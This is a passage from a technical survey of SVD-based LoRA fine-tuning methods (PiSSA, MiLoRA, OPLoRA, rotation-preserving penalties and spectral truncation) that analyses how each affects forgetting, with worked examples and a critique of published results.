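Two variants of LoRA, PiSSA and MiLoRA, take r singular components out of W, use them as the starting values of A and B, and freeze everything else:

B = U_r√Σ_r, A = √Σ_rV_rᵀ, frozen part = W − BA

Here U_r, Σ_r and V_r hold the chosen components. The frozen part and BA add up to W, so the model initially behaves exactly like the base model.

In *PiSSA*, Meng, Wang and Zhang (2024) train the r strongest singular components of W. They argue that ordinary LoRA makes little progress in its early steps because its B matrix starts at zero, which makes the gradients small. W acts most strongly along its dominant directions, so training those directly should fit the new data faster and come closer to full fine-tuning.

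Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *MiLoRA*, start the update in the layer's r weakest singular directions. They argue that the strong components hold the essential pretrained knowledge and the weak ones hold noise or rarely used information, so starting there should do less damage. They considered forcing the update to stay in the weak directions but chose to set only the starting point, which is simpler and more flexible.

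Each method beat ordinary LoRA in its own paper. *OPLoRA* (Xiong and Xie, 2025) later tested both alongside its own method. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K after training on MetaMathQA, a set of mathematics problems with worked answers.

| Experiment | LoRA | PiSSA | MiLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, LLaMA-2-7B | 42.3 | 53.1 | not tested |
| Wang and colleagues, LLaMA-2-7B | 60.6 | 58.2 | 63.5 |
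| Xiong and Xie, LLaMA-2-7B | 44.9 | 48.1 | 45.3 |
| Xiong and Xie, Qwen2.5-7B | 82.2 | 74.5 | 82.5 |

PiSSA also beat full fine-tuning in the first experiment (53.1 against 49.1). MiLoRA scored below the full fine-tuning result of 66.5, which Wang and colleagues took from another paper.

Training settings probably explain much of the disagreement. Meng and colleagues trained for about 800 steps at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, ten times lower than common LoRA defaults. At the same learning rate, PiSSA changes the weights faster than ordinary LoRA. For example, if r = 1 and the strongest singular value is 4, B and A each start with length 2. If one step moves each of them by a small length h, the product BA can change by up to 2h + 2h = 4h. In ordinary LoRA, B starts at zero and a row of A is typically about 0.6 long, so the same step changes the product by about 0.6h. PiSSA's advantage at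 a low learning rate could therefore come from larger steps and have little to do with which directions it trains.

*The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025) supports this explanation. Its method, LoRAM, starts from fixed perpendicular directions unrelated to W's singular directions and sets their scale from simple statistics of the pretrained weights. The paper argues that this approximates most of the benefit of PiSSA-style starting points, because that benefit comes from scaling up the update.

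### Why the starting point wears off

Neither starting point keeps training where it began. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the whole weight matrix. The gradient for B is GAᵀ and the gradient for A is BᵀG, so a small step of size η changes the product by

−η(GAᵀA + BBᵀG)

MiLoRA initializes A and B so that AᵀA and BBᵀ contain only weak directions. The first term, GAᵀA, acts only on weak input directions but can change any output direction that G does, including dominant ones. The second term, BBᵀG, changes only weak output directions but can act on any input direction that G does. The first step can therefore change both mixed blocks, and changes there rotate the dominant subspaces. That step changes the top block only at second order, but afterwards A and B contain dominant directions, and nothing prevents later steps from changing the top block.

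Training also overwrites the weak starting values quickly. For a singular value of 0.01, a column of B has length 0.1, and in a matrix with 4,096 rows its typical entry is 0.0016. Adam at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ can move an entry that far in about five steps. For a singular value of 4, the typical entry is 0.031, and Adam would need about 100 steps.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SDC-LoRA*, observed this drift in training. Updates that began in weak directions moved steadily towards the dominant subspace, where they put more and more of their energy. Their remedy splits the gradient into a part along the dominant subspace and the rest, and trains with

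γG_dominant + G_rest

where γ shrinks the dominant part. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a Qwen2.5-7B chat model on mathematics and code. The method reduced forgetting on MMLU, TruthfulQA (which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions) and HellaSwag, and it matched or improved accuracy on the target tasks.

In *Least but not Last*, Quercia, Bangun and colleagues (2026) tried starting points between those of PiSSA, which trains the largest singular components, and MiLoRA, which trains the smallest. They fine-tuned an image model trained on ImageNet on eleven other image datasets. Each run trained 32 consecutive singular components out of 768 and froze the rest. Averaged over six of the datasets, ImageNet accuracy fell by 7.9 points for PiSSA, 4.6 for MiLoRA and 3.2 when training started at component 256. It fell by 10.7 points for ordinary LoRA and 8.5 for full fine-tuning.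 Accuracy on the new datasets was almost the same for every starting point.

This U-shaped pattern doesn't fit the usual argument for training weak directions. When Quercia and colleagues deleted one component at a time from the pretrained model, the damage fell steadily from the strongest component to the weakest. MiLoRA should therefore have forgotten least if forgetting depended only on the starting point. But training at either extreme also changed the frozen components, including the strongest, because the trained directions rotated.

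The language experiment used LLaMA-2-7B at rank 128, with four runs per setting. Forgetting here is a cross-entropy loss that measures how far the fine-tuned model's predictions move from the base model's, so lower is better.

| Starting component and settings | Mathematics accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| First (PiSSA), its original settings | 39.5 | 3.26 |
| First (PiSSA), higher learning rate | 21.3 ± 22.2 | 7.23 |
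| 2,048th, higher learning rate | 42.5 | 3.64 |
| Last 128 (MiLoRA), higher learning rate | 32.0 ± 21.4 | 5.00 |
| Last 128 (MiLoRA), its original settings (rank 64) | 40.2 | 4.27 |

The large spreads come from runs in which the gradients exploded. MiLoRA's 32.0 ± 21.4 would result if one run in four scored zero and the others scored about 43, which is as well as the middle components did. So the middle components' advantage over MiLoRA at the higher learning rate seems to be stability. PiSSA forgot least at its original, lower learning rate. Starting from the middle components therefore gave higher accuracy but slightly more forgetting, and a larger update would have the same effect.

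### Forbidding changes to the dominant directions

Xiong and Xie replace the starting point with a rule that holds throughout training. They project the LoRA update away from the dominant directions on both sides:

ΔW = (I − U_kU_kᵀ)BA(I − V_kV_kᵀ)

In the block picture, this sets the top block and both mixed blocks to zero. The strongest k components then stay exactly the same, as shown in the section on rotation.

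Projecting on the output side alone does not protect the dominant directions. In the running example, diag(1, 0.5, 0.4) with k = 1, that projection clears only the first row of the update. The concentrated update puts 0.12 in row 3, column 1, so the projection leaves it unchanged, and it still turns the top output direction by 8.1°. The input-side projection clears the first column, including that entry.

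Protecting the top k singular directions of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix removes only 0.8% of the energy of an unstructured update with k = 16, and 6% with k = 128. Trained LoRA updates may lose more, since Chen and Tan (2026) report that these updates often concentrate energy on the leading pretrained directions. Their method, HiP-LoRA, uses separate update channels for the dominant subspace and the rest of the matrix.

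The rule also doesn't prevent intruder dimensions. A strong update can still create a new dominant direction from the thousands of unprotected ones. The protected components keep their strengths and directions, but some may no longer rank among the top k.

Xiong and Xie compared the method with ordinary LoRA on LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. In *Dynamic BB-OPLoRA*, Sharifian, Herold and colleagues (2026) repeated the Qwen comparison with six random seeds and added a relaxed version of the rule. They argue that full protection limits learning, particularly near the cutoff, where a protected direction may be barely stronger than an unprotected one.

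Their version splits the protected directions into a rigid core and a flexible border. The core can't change. The border directions can mix with one another, but not with the core or with the unprotected directions:

ΔW = (I − U_kU_kᵀ)X(I − V_kV_kᵀ) + U_bMV_bᵀ, with ‖DMD‖_F ≤ η

X is the ordinary LoRA update, and U_b and V_b hold the border directions. M is the border part of X, scaled down when necessary to stay within the budget η. Because of the diagonal matrix D, changes to stronger border directions use more of the budget. During training, η grows when a large share of the gradient falls in the border block and shrinks when the share is small.

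The table shows results after training on 100,000 mathematics examples. Retention is the average score on three question-answering tests unrelated to mathematics (ARC-e, ARC-c and SIQA).

| Experiment and method | GSM8K | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Xiong and Xie, LLaMA-2-7B: LoRA | 44.9 | 49.6 |
| 128 directions protected | 49.4 | 51.7 |
| Xiong and Xie, Qwen2.5-7B: LoRA | 82.2 | 61.0 |
| 128 directions protected | 83.7 | 61.8 |
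| Sharifian and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B: LoRA | 74.2 | 53.8 |
| 16 directions protected | 76.4 | 54.5 |
| 128 directions protected | 77.7 | 56.0 |
| 12 in the core, 4 in the border | 79.6 | 57.4 |
| 16 in the core, 4 in the border | 82.2 | 55.7 |

Protection improved both measures, but mostly by only a few points. The LoRA baseline on Qwen differs by eight points between the two papers, although Sharifian and colleagues matched the reported LoRA settings where they could. After training on common-sense questions, their average scores over all tests and six seeds were 63.9 for LoRA and 64.2 for both levels of rigid protection, a gap no larger than the spread between seeds. The best relaxed version reached 65.6. In the original paper, LoRA and the version with 16 protected directions have identical scores on all three retention tests after common-sense training of LLaMA-2-7B, which may be a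 copying error.

One row of the table is evidence against the explanation that rigidity was the problem. The version with 16 core and 4 border directions protects the same 16 directions as the rigid version and also restricts the next four. Apart from allowing up to four extra ranks, it permits fewer updates than the rigid version, yet it scored 82.2 on GSM8K, compared with 76.4 for the rigid version. The gain in that comparison therefore can't come from greater freedom near the cut. The other versions do loosen the rule, and they also improved.

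Xiong and Xie relate forgetting to ρ_k, the share of an update's energy that writes to the k dominant output directions. Across the methods they tested on LLaMA-2-7B, a lower ρ_k went with better retention. But ρ_k covers only the output side, and they measured it only in the first layer's query matrix. PiSSA had the highest ρ_k and often the worst retention, but it may simply have moved the weights further, which ρ_k doesn't measure because it is a share of the update.

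PiCa imposes a contrasting constraint and keeps the update inside the base matrix's column space, meaning the outputs that W can produce. For a full-rank square matrix, which already spans every output direction, the rule has an effect only if it counts just the strongest ones:

ΔW = U_kU_kᵀX

This keeps the top block and one of the mixed blocks, so it can still turn the dominant subspaces. In the running example with k = 1, it permits a change of 0.12 in row 1, column 3. This change is the earlier concentrated update with inputs and outputs swapped, so it turns the top input direction by 8.1° and the top output direction by 3.2°. Such a method protects the base model's output directions more than its input directions.

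### Penalising change in the top block

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* uses a penalty instead of a ban, and applies it to full fine-tuning. For each weight matrix, it adds to the training loss

λ‖U_kᵀ(W′ − W)V_k‖_F²

which is λ times the squared size of the top block of the update. All the main experiments use k = 768 and λ = 1.

The argument for the penalty starts from a second-order expansion of the loss on some task. If Δw is the update written as one long vector,

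loss after ≈ loss before + ⟨gradient, Δw⟩ + ½ΔwᵀHΔw

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. For the new task, the gradient is large and the first-order term gives the improvement. For an ability the base model already has, the gradient should be close to zero, so the curvature term dominates and measures forgetting. Moving the same distance costs 100 times as much in a direction with curvature 100 as in a direction with curvature 1. The ideal method would therefore avoid directions in which old abilities have high curvature.

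The Hessian of a language model is far too large to compute. A common substitute is the Fisher information, which one can estimate from the gradients of individual examples, but storing all of it is also impractical. The paper therefore looks for a cheap substitute in the SVD of the weights. It measures the share of the squared gradient that falls in the top r-by-r block:

share = Σ‖U_rᵀG_tV_r‖_F² / Σ‖G_t‖_F²

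where G_t is the gradient for example t and both sums run over the sampled examples. A block with 5% of the entries held about 20% of the gradient energy, four times what an even spread would give.

This is modest evidence for such a broad conclusion. The measurement covers only the query matrix of the first attention layer in each model, and 80% of the energy lies outside the block. The paper also notes that Fisher estimates can differ from true curvature away from an optimum. The value k = 768 comes from the 5% figure, but it covers 3.5% of the entries of that matrix in Llama-3.1-8B, 4.6% in Qwen2.5-7B and 14% in Qwen2.5-3B.

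A simplified model in the appendix shows why a penalty can be better than a ban. It treats each entry of the update separately, with g as the new task's gradient at that entry and h as its curvature. Ordinary training moves the entry by g/h, and a penalty of strength λ reduces this to g/(h + 2λ). With h = λ = 1, the penalised step is a third as long and keeps 56% of the improvement on the new task. It causes only 11% of the forgetting, because forgetting grows with the square of the step. In this model, protecting an entry is worthwhile when old abilities are sensitive enough to it. Once the protected block covers the sensitive entries, enlarging it only slows learning.

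The experiments fine-tuned three instruction-following models on about 25,000 mathematics problems. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks and on six others covering science, general knowledge, instruction following, truthfulness and safety. The last column shows the safety score separately.

| Model | Training | Mathematics | Other benchmarks | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
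| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 17.6 | 41.6 | 59.4 |
| | Ordinary SFT | 25.7 | 43.3 | 57.8 |
| | With penalty | 26.0 | 43.4 | 60.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 36.5 | 54.1 | 73.0 |
| | Ordinary SFT | 37.8 | 52.7 | 70.3 |
| | With penalty | 39.2 | 53.4 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 26.7 | 47.3 | 65.9 |
| | Ordinary SFT | 25.7 | 41.1 | 60.0 |
| | With penalty | 26.9 | 42.8 | 60.8 |

The penalty gave higher averages than ordinary SFT on both sets of benchmarks for all three models. It prevented about half of the loss on the other benchmarks for Qwen2.5-7B and about a quarter for Qwen2.5-3B. However, it prevented only 0.2 of the 2.7 points of safety loss on the larger Qwen model and 0.8 of 5.9 on the smaller one. Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which reweights the training loss by the model's own token probabilities, preserved more safety on both Qwen models (72.4 and 66.0), but the models learned less mathematics.

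Ordinary SFT improved Llama's average on the other benchmarks. The paper attributes this to the first-order term, because Llama's update mostly pointed in a direction that lowers the loss on those benchmarks. This first-order effect was weaker in the Qwen models and changed sign between layers. The curvature argument assumes that the model is already near an optimum for its old abilities, so it doesn't hold for Llama.

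The advantage persisted after 100 further steps of RL on mathematics. The models that had trained with the penalty averaged 45.2, 56.3 and 45.5 on the other benchmarks, compared with 43.9, 55.2 and 44.0 for those that began with ordinary SFT. Their safety scores were within half a point of each other.

### Whether the penalty prevents rotation

The paper's appendix splits the update into four blocks and states that the penalty leaves all but the top block free. To first order, the dominant subspace turns through the mixed blocks, so training could still turn it even with an infinitely strong penalty, although the method's name suggests otherwise.

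In the running example with k = 1, the penalty is zero for the concentrated update in row 3, column 1, although that update rotates the top output direction by 8.1°. Adding 0.12 to the first diagonal entry gives a penalty of 0.0144λ but doesn't rotate any singular direction. To hold the subspace in place, a penalty would have to cover the mixed blocks. With k = 768 in a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, these blocks contain 30% of the entries, about nine times as many as the top block.

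The paper nevertheless measured less rotation with the penalty than with ordinary SFT in most layers of all three models. It measured the principal angles of the 512 strongest output directions, while the penalty protected 768. By the first-order formula, a direction tilts most easily towards others of similar strength, so the 500th, for example, turns readily towards the 520th. That tilt moves the 512-direction subspace, but the entries that cause it lie inside the protected block. The penalty should therefore reduce the rotation of the top 512 directions but have little effect on the rotation of the top 768. Measuring the angles at k = 768, on both the input and output sides, would test this.

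Curvature explains the results better than rotation does. If the top block contains unusually sensitive entries, penalising changes there should reduce forgetting whether or not the subspace rotates.

### Limiting how far the weights move

When k covers the whole matrix, the penalty becomes λ‖W′ − W‖_F², the squared displacement scaled by λ. This is ordinary L2 anchoring, which pulls every weight back towards its starting value and ignores the singular directions. The paper's sweep over k therefore compares restricting the direction of the update with restricting its size. The scores on the other benchmarks differ slightly from those above because this sweep used one answer per question instead of four.

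| Setting | Llama-3.1-8B: mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B: other | Qwen2.5-7B: mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 17.6 | 40.6 | 36.5 | 55.3 |
| Plain LoRA, rank 32 | 18.9 | 41.1 | 35.2 | 48.6 |
| Ordinary SFT (k = 0) | 25.7 | 41.6 | 37.8 | 51.1 |
| k = 256 | 26.0 | 44.2 | 38.6 | 52.9 |
| k = 512 | 26.5 | 43.7 | 38.9 | 53.0 |
| k = 768 | 26.0 | 45.2 | 39.2 | 53.2 |
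| k = 2,048 | 24.0 | 43.0 | 38.4 | 54.6 |
| All directions (L2 anchoring) | 18.2 | 41.1 | 37.1 | 55.2 |

On Llama, intermediate values of k were best on both measures, and full anchoring prevented almost all learning. On Qwen, retention rose steadily with k. Full anchoring kept the other benchmarks almost exactly at the base model's level but lost about half of the small gain from SFT. Safety scores followed no clear pattern. On Llama, they were 57.9 for ordinary SFT, 68.7 at k = 512 and 58.8 at k = 2,048, so differences of a few points in a single benchmark probably mean little.

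The sweep kept λ at 1 for every k, which makes full anchoring a much stronger constraint than anchoring at k = 768. In a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, full anchoring penalises 28 times as many entries. A smaller λ would let the fully anchored model learn more, and might give as good a trade-off as k = 768. Isolating the value of protecting the dominant directions would require tuning λ separately for each k.

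An anchor penalty can also hold some weights more strongly than others. Elastic weight consolidation, an older method, uses (λ/2)Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ′ − wᵢ)², where Fᵢ is the Fisher estimate of how much the old tasks depend on weight i. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) applies this idea to LoRA. It estimates importance from data in the model's original domain and penalizes changes only to the small A and B matrices, which keeps the overhead low. This method limits how far the weights move and in which directions, but it chooses those directions from data instead of from the SVD. A later section covers protection based on a model's internal activations.

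Several methods limit the size of a LoRA update, and they favour different shapes. L2-LoRA adds a squared penalty to LoRA training. If the penalty applies to the product BA, it is the same for a concentrated update and a spread-out update of equal displacement. Ordinary weight decay on A and B penalizes the spread-out update more, because the smallest possible value of ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) for a given product is the sum of the product's singular values. For the two example updates with a displacement of 0.12, that sum is 0.12 for the concentrated one and 3 × 0.0693 = 0.208 for the spread-out one. Weight decay on the two factors therefore favours concentrated updates, which are the kind that create intruders.

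Clipping has the opposite effect. It replaces every singular value s of the update with the smaller of s and a limit c. With c = 0.0693, the spread-out update stays the same and the concentrated one shrinks by 42%. Wi and Park develop this approach in *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, starting from a theoretical result that links uncontrolled growth of the adapter's singular values to forgetting. They also find that fine-tuning can reuse the strong pretrained components largely as they are, while the weak ones need more adaptation, which agrees with MiLoRA's premise.

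The α cap from the previous section is less selective because it scales down the whole update, and its benefit came mostly from making the update smaller. Update size also confounds most comparisons in this section. Models trained with different methods at the same learning rate can end up at very different distances from the base model, and a model that moves less usually forgets less. A fair test would train a model with each method to the same displacement and the same accuracy on the new task, then compare what the models had forgotten.

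In theory, a cap on the update's spectral norm limits both the change in the layer's output and the rotation of the strongest directions, but it can't stop two directions of nearly equal strength from swapping places across the top-k cutoff. Xiong and Xie's projection keeps the chosen k components exactly, but it doesn't limit how much the layer's output changes for inputs along the unprotected directions.

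## Truncating the weights or the update

Spectral truncation keeps a matrix's largest singular components and deletes the rest. A developer can truncate the base matrix W, the update ΔW or the fine-tuned matrix W′ = W + ΔW. The three operations give different matrices, so a result about one doesn't automatically apply to the others.

### What truncation removes

Let W_r be the sum of the r strongest singular components of W. By the Eckart–Young theorem, no matrix of rank r or less is closer to W than W_r, and the distance between them is the square root of the sum of the discarded squared singular values:

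‖W − W_r‖_F = √(σᵣ₊₁² + σᵣ₊₂² + …)

W_r is also the closest in the spectral norm, where the distance is σᵣ₊₁.

Both results follow from the bounds in the section on singular values. The singular values of a rank-r matrix Z are all zero after the r-th, so by Mirsky's inequality the distance from W to Z is at least the square root above. W_r achieves exactly that distance. Weyl's inequality gives the spectral-norm version in the same way.

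Truncating the running example, W = diag(1, 0.5, 0.4), to rank 2 gives diag(1, 0.5, 0), a distance of 0.4 from W, or 34% of W's norm. If fine-tuning adds 0.02 to the second diagonal entry of W and 0.05 to the third, then W′ = diag(1, 0.52, 0.45), and the displacement is 0.054, about 4.5% of W's norm.

| Operation | Resulting matrix | Distance from W′ |
|---|---|---|
| Truncate W to rank 2, then add the whole update | diag(1, 0.52, 0.05) | 0.40 |
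| Truncate the update to rank 1, then add it to W | diag(1, 0.5, 0.45) | 0.02 |
| Truncate W′ to rank 2 | diag(1, 0.52, 0) | 0.45 |

Truncating the update keeps its larger change and drops the smaller one, while truncating W′ does the opposite because the larger change lies in the weakest direction of W′. If fine-tuning had changed only the third entry, truncating W′ would have given diag(1, 0.5, 0), the same as truncating the base matrix, and none of the update would have been kept.

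Real updates are small enough that truncating W′ can remove them. An update with a relative displacement of 1% has 0.01% of the energy of W. A truncation of W′ that keeps 99% of the energy removes a hundred times the energy of the whole update, so the update survives only if it lies mostly in the retained directions. Xiong and Xie's projection, from the previous section, puts the whole update outside the k protected directions. Truncating the result to rank k therefore gives back the truncated base matrix, unless an unprotected direction has become strong enough to enter the top k.

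The theorem also treats every input direction alike, but a layer's real inputs may be much larger along some directions than others. A direction with a singular value of 0.4 and an input of size 5 contributes more to the output than one with a singular value of 1 and an input of size 1. The closest matrix of a given rank may therefore not be the one whose outputs are closest to the original's.

### Truncating the base matrix

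Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, found that truncating a single base matrix can make a language model more accurate. Their method, layer-selective rank reduction (LASER), involves no training. It tries many combinations of matrix type, layer and share of the rank to keep, picks the one that scores best on 20% of a dataset, and reports its accuracy on the other 80%.

The main example is GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on CounterFact, a set of factual questions. Truncating one layer raised accuracy from 13.3% to 24.1%, and truncating several raised it to 29.2%. The single-layer truncations did little harm to general ability, with perplexity on the model's own training data rising from 4.8 to between 4.9 and 5.0. The gains came mainly from MLP matrices in the later layers. Truncating early MLP layers did harm, while attention matrices tolerated heavy truncation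 but improved little.

The newly correct answers were mostly about facts that were rare in the training data. Before truncation, GPT-J had often answered those questions with a common word such as "the". When Sharma and colleagues rebuilt the matrix from its weak components alone, the model produced either common words or a wrong answer of the right kind. They suggest that the weak and strong components favour conflicting answers, and that these combine to produce a generic word.

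Results on other tasks varied. LLaMA-2-7B improved from 44.8% to 63.4% on a test of reasoning about beliefs but only from 35.6% to 37.6% on CounterFact, and GPT-J did not improve on HotPotQA, a question-answering test (19.6% before, 19.5% after). The cut was chosen separately for each model and dataset, so the experiments show that some cut often helps a particular task, but not that weak directions are noise. Accuracy and loss did not always improve together. GPT-J's accuracy at inferring gender from a short biography rose from 70.9% to 97.5%, while its loss worsened from 3.86 to 4.20.

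Later evidence on whether weak directions can be discarded is less direct. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, rebuilt the MLP matrices of LLaMA3-8B from their strongest components and tested the model on four GLUE tasks. With only the components that made up the top 5% of the sum of the singular values, the model recovered about 62.6% of its original performance. That figure is hard to interpret because the tasks have only two or three possible answers, so a model that guessed in the right format would also recover a good part of the score.

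They then divided each matrix's input directions into ten groups, each holding a tenth of the sum of the singular values, and added a random perturbation to one group at a time. All the perturbations had the same Frobenius norm. Perturbing the strongest two groups sharply reduced performance, and perturbing the weakest three had little or no effect.

The comparison favours the weak groups because they contain more directions, which spreads the perturbation more thinly. In a matrix with 4,096 output directions, for example, a random perturbation of a top group of 100 input directions would have almost three times the spectral norm of an equally large one in a bottom group of 1,600. Some of the sensitivity of the dominant directions therefore comes from the design of the test. The test also adds noise to weak directions rather than deleting them, so it supports writing new information there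 more than it supports discarding them. Quercia and colleagues did delete components one at a time, in an image model, and found that the weakest mattered least.

### Errors across two layers

Ziran Liu and colleagues bound the error when two consecutive matrices both lose their weak directions. Let W₁ act first and W₂ second, and let t₁ and t₂ be the Eckart–Young errors from truncating each one. The product of the truncated matrices then differs from W₂W₁ by at most

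‖W₂‖₂ t₁ + ‖W₁‖₂ t₂

The first term of the bound is the error from truncating W₁, which W₂ can stretch by at most a factor of its spectral norm. The second is the error from truncating W₂, applied to an input that W₁ has already stretched. If both matrices are diag(1, 0.5, 0.4) and we keep two directions of each, each term is 0.4 and the bound is 0.8. The true error is only 0.16, because the direction dropped from W₁ is also the weakest input direction of W₂.

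The bound can be too loose to use in practice. For two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, each with Frobenius norm F and a stable rank of 150, keeping 99% of each matrix's energy gives a bound of about 0.016F². If the singular directions of the two matrices are unrelated, the product W₂W₁ also has a norm of about 0.016F², so the bound allows an error as large as the product itself. To lower the bound to a tenth of the product's norm, the truncation could discard only about 0.01% of each matrix's energy. The bound also does not account for any activation function or normalisation between the two matrices.

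Ziran Liu and colleagues find that truncation preserves the pattern of connections between groups of channels in neighbouring layers if the error is smaller than certain margins, such as the energy gap between connections that count as active and those that don't. These margins vary between models, so anyone who relies on the result has to compute them for each one. The paper includes heatmaps for models including Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3-8B, but the researchers state that a clear pattern in a heatmap doesn't establish that the margins hold.

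### Cutting a full update down to a low rank

Truncating the update leaves the base matrix intact, so it can remove only changes made by fine-tuning. If a full update kept its effect after truncation to a low rank, a developer could store it as a small adapter. Altaf cites Ryu and colleagues (2023) for storing fine-tuned models this way.

A low-rank approximation captures only part of a typical update's energy. In the instruction-tuning update to Qwen2.5-0.5B, the strongest direction holds 4.2% of the energy on average, so 16 directions can hold at most about 67%. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the error of a rank-16 approximation would be at least about 57% of the update's length.

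Altaf tested whether the model needs the discarded part by deleting parts of the update that turned Qwen3-0.6B's base model into its instruct model, then scoring the result on 300 GSM8K problems. Deleting the weakest directions, which held 1.1% of the update's energy, made no measurable difference. Truncating at the stable rank, which keeps about 12% of the directions on average, deleted 59% of the energy and lowered accuracy by 4.2 points.

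The loss of only four points on GSM8K is a poor measure of how much of this update survived such heavy truncation. The base model already solves 59.5% of the problems when its prompt includes eight worked examples, compared with 64.5% for the instruct model with an ordinary chat prompt. Much of what the model learned in fine-tuning is probably how to respond to a chat prompt, and a few strong directions may be enough for that.

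### An edit based on effective rank

Wu and colleagues (2025) proposed Timber, an edit that shrinks the weak part of an update instead of deleting it. It keeps the k strongest directions, where k is the update's effective rank, and multiplies the rest by a factor λ (recommended value 0.2). They reported that this raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on GPQA from 23.7% to 28.8%.

Altaf tested the edit against two controls on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, with eight answers per problem. One control halves the part of the update beyond the stable rank, and the other multiplies the whole update by about 0.75, which makes it equally small.

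| Edit to the update | Energy left at full strength | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in eight tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 62.3 | 85.1 |
| Timber, λ = 0.2 | 98.9% | 62.3 | 85.3 |
| Timber, λ = 0.5 | 98.9% | 63.1 | 85.9 |
| Part beyond the stable rank × 0.5 | 41.4% | 62.9 | 86.9 |
| Whole update × 0.75 | 0% | 65.8 | 87.8 |

Timber had no measurable effect because its cutoff depends on the update's effective rank, which is so close to that of noise that the edit keeps 83% of the directions and changes only about 1% of the energy. Rounding also distorts such a small change. Running the edited model in bf16 altered the edit by 16% of its size at λ = 0.2 and by 25% at λ = 0.5.

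Uniform shrinking gave the largest gain, 3.4 points of average accuracy, so on this test the benefit came from making the update smaller, whichever directions it used. On GPQA, Altaf's unedited model scored 25.9%, and Timber changed the score by less than a point at all three values of λ. With only 198 questions, that result rules out a gain of five points but not one of one to three. The larger edits seemed to lower average accuracy on GPQA by 3 to 5 points, although the uncertainty ranges just reach zero. Shrinking an update therefore doesn't reliably improve accuracy either. Altaf didn't test the model's thinking mode, where Wu and colleagues also report gains.

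### Cutting a finished LoRA update

LoRA updates are already low-rank, but some researchers think part of even a small adapter is harmful. In *Fine-Tuning with Reserved Majority for Noise Reduction*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters for Llama3-8B-Instruct on mathematics, then randomly deleted some of the r channels that connect A and B. Accuracy on SVAMP, another set of school mathematics problems, rose even when only 10% of the channels remained.

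They changed α at the same time, from twice the original rank to the reduced rank. By their description, this lowers the multiplier α/r from 2 to at most 1, so the remaining channels also lose at least half their strength. As in Altaf's test, the gain could come mostly from the smaller update rather than from the choice of channels.

Their method, NoRM, replaces random deletion with an SVD of the finished update. It keeps the c strongest components, choosing c for each matrix to maximise the overlap between the update's output directions and the r strongest output directions of the base matrix. They reason that components unlike the base weights are more likely to encode hallucinations. The methods in the previous section are based on the opposite idea, that updates should avoid the dominant directions.

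The overlap score is flawed for truncated updates. It compares r output directions, but an update truncated to rank c has only c real ones, so the other r − c are arbitrary. The real directions' contribution to the score can only grow as c rises, so a truncated update can score higher than the full one only if the arbitrary directions happen to overlap the base directions more than the deleted ones did.

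The models nevertheless improved. The table gives average scores over seven general tests after training on 100,000 instruction examples.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 64 | NoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 59.1 | 59.2 | 61.7 |
| Llama3-8B | 56.4 | 54.2 | 58.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.4 | 47.4 | 50.8 |

An ablation (a test that changes one part of a method) suggests that NoRM gains almost as much from keeping the weakest components as from keeping the strongest. On a mix of nine general, mathematics and code scores for Llama3-8B, NoRM averaged 58.2 with the strongest components and 57.8 with the weakest, compared with 52.3 for uncut LoRA. Some other selection rules did much worse, and a version based on principal component analysis averaged only 53.4. Scaling the whole LoRA update down to the same size would show how much of the gain comes from deleting particular components rather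 than from shrinking the update.

### Reweighting a finished LoRA update

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Surgery*, keep all of an adapter's components and change only their strengths. For each component of the update, they compute

g = uᵀGv

where u and v are its output and input directions and G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the update, calculated on 128 examples. A negative g means that strengthening the component would lower the loss. The most aggressive version strengthens components with negative g and weakens those with positive g. A gentler version ignores the sign and strengthens the components to which the loss is most sensitive. By default, both keep the sum of the singular values fixed. They edit only the attention output and MLP down matrices, which comes to 1,024 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B and 1,152 in Qwen3-8B.

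| Model and test | Unedited | Random reweighting | Gentle version | Aggressive version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, mathematics (GSM8K) | 65.7 | 66.1 | 66.8 | 61.4 |
| Llama, code (HumanEval) | 48.8 | 48.8 | 49.4 | 47.6 |
| Llama, instruction following (IFEval) | 30.5 | 30.6 | 31.2 | 22.3 |
| Llama, common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 74.0 | 74.3 | 73.5 | 78.4 |
| Qwen, mathematics (GSM8K) | 81.5 | 81.0 | 80.2 | 81.6 |
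| Qwen, code (HumanEval) | 48.8 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 51.2 |
| Qwen, instruction following (IFEval) | 59.0 | 59.7 | 55.2 | 17.3 |
| Qwen, common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 85.5 | 85.2 | 85.1 | 85.3 |

Tian and colleagues report that the best edit beat the original adapter in seven of the eight cases. That count uses the best of four edits, chosen after seeing the results. One of the four is random reweighting, which alone beat the unedited adapter in five cases, though never by more than 0.7 points. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so Qwen's gain from 48.8 to 51.2 is four more problems solved. The only large gain is 4.4 points on CommonsenseQA. The aggressive version made the model worse in five of the eight cases.

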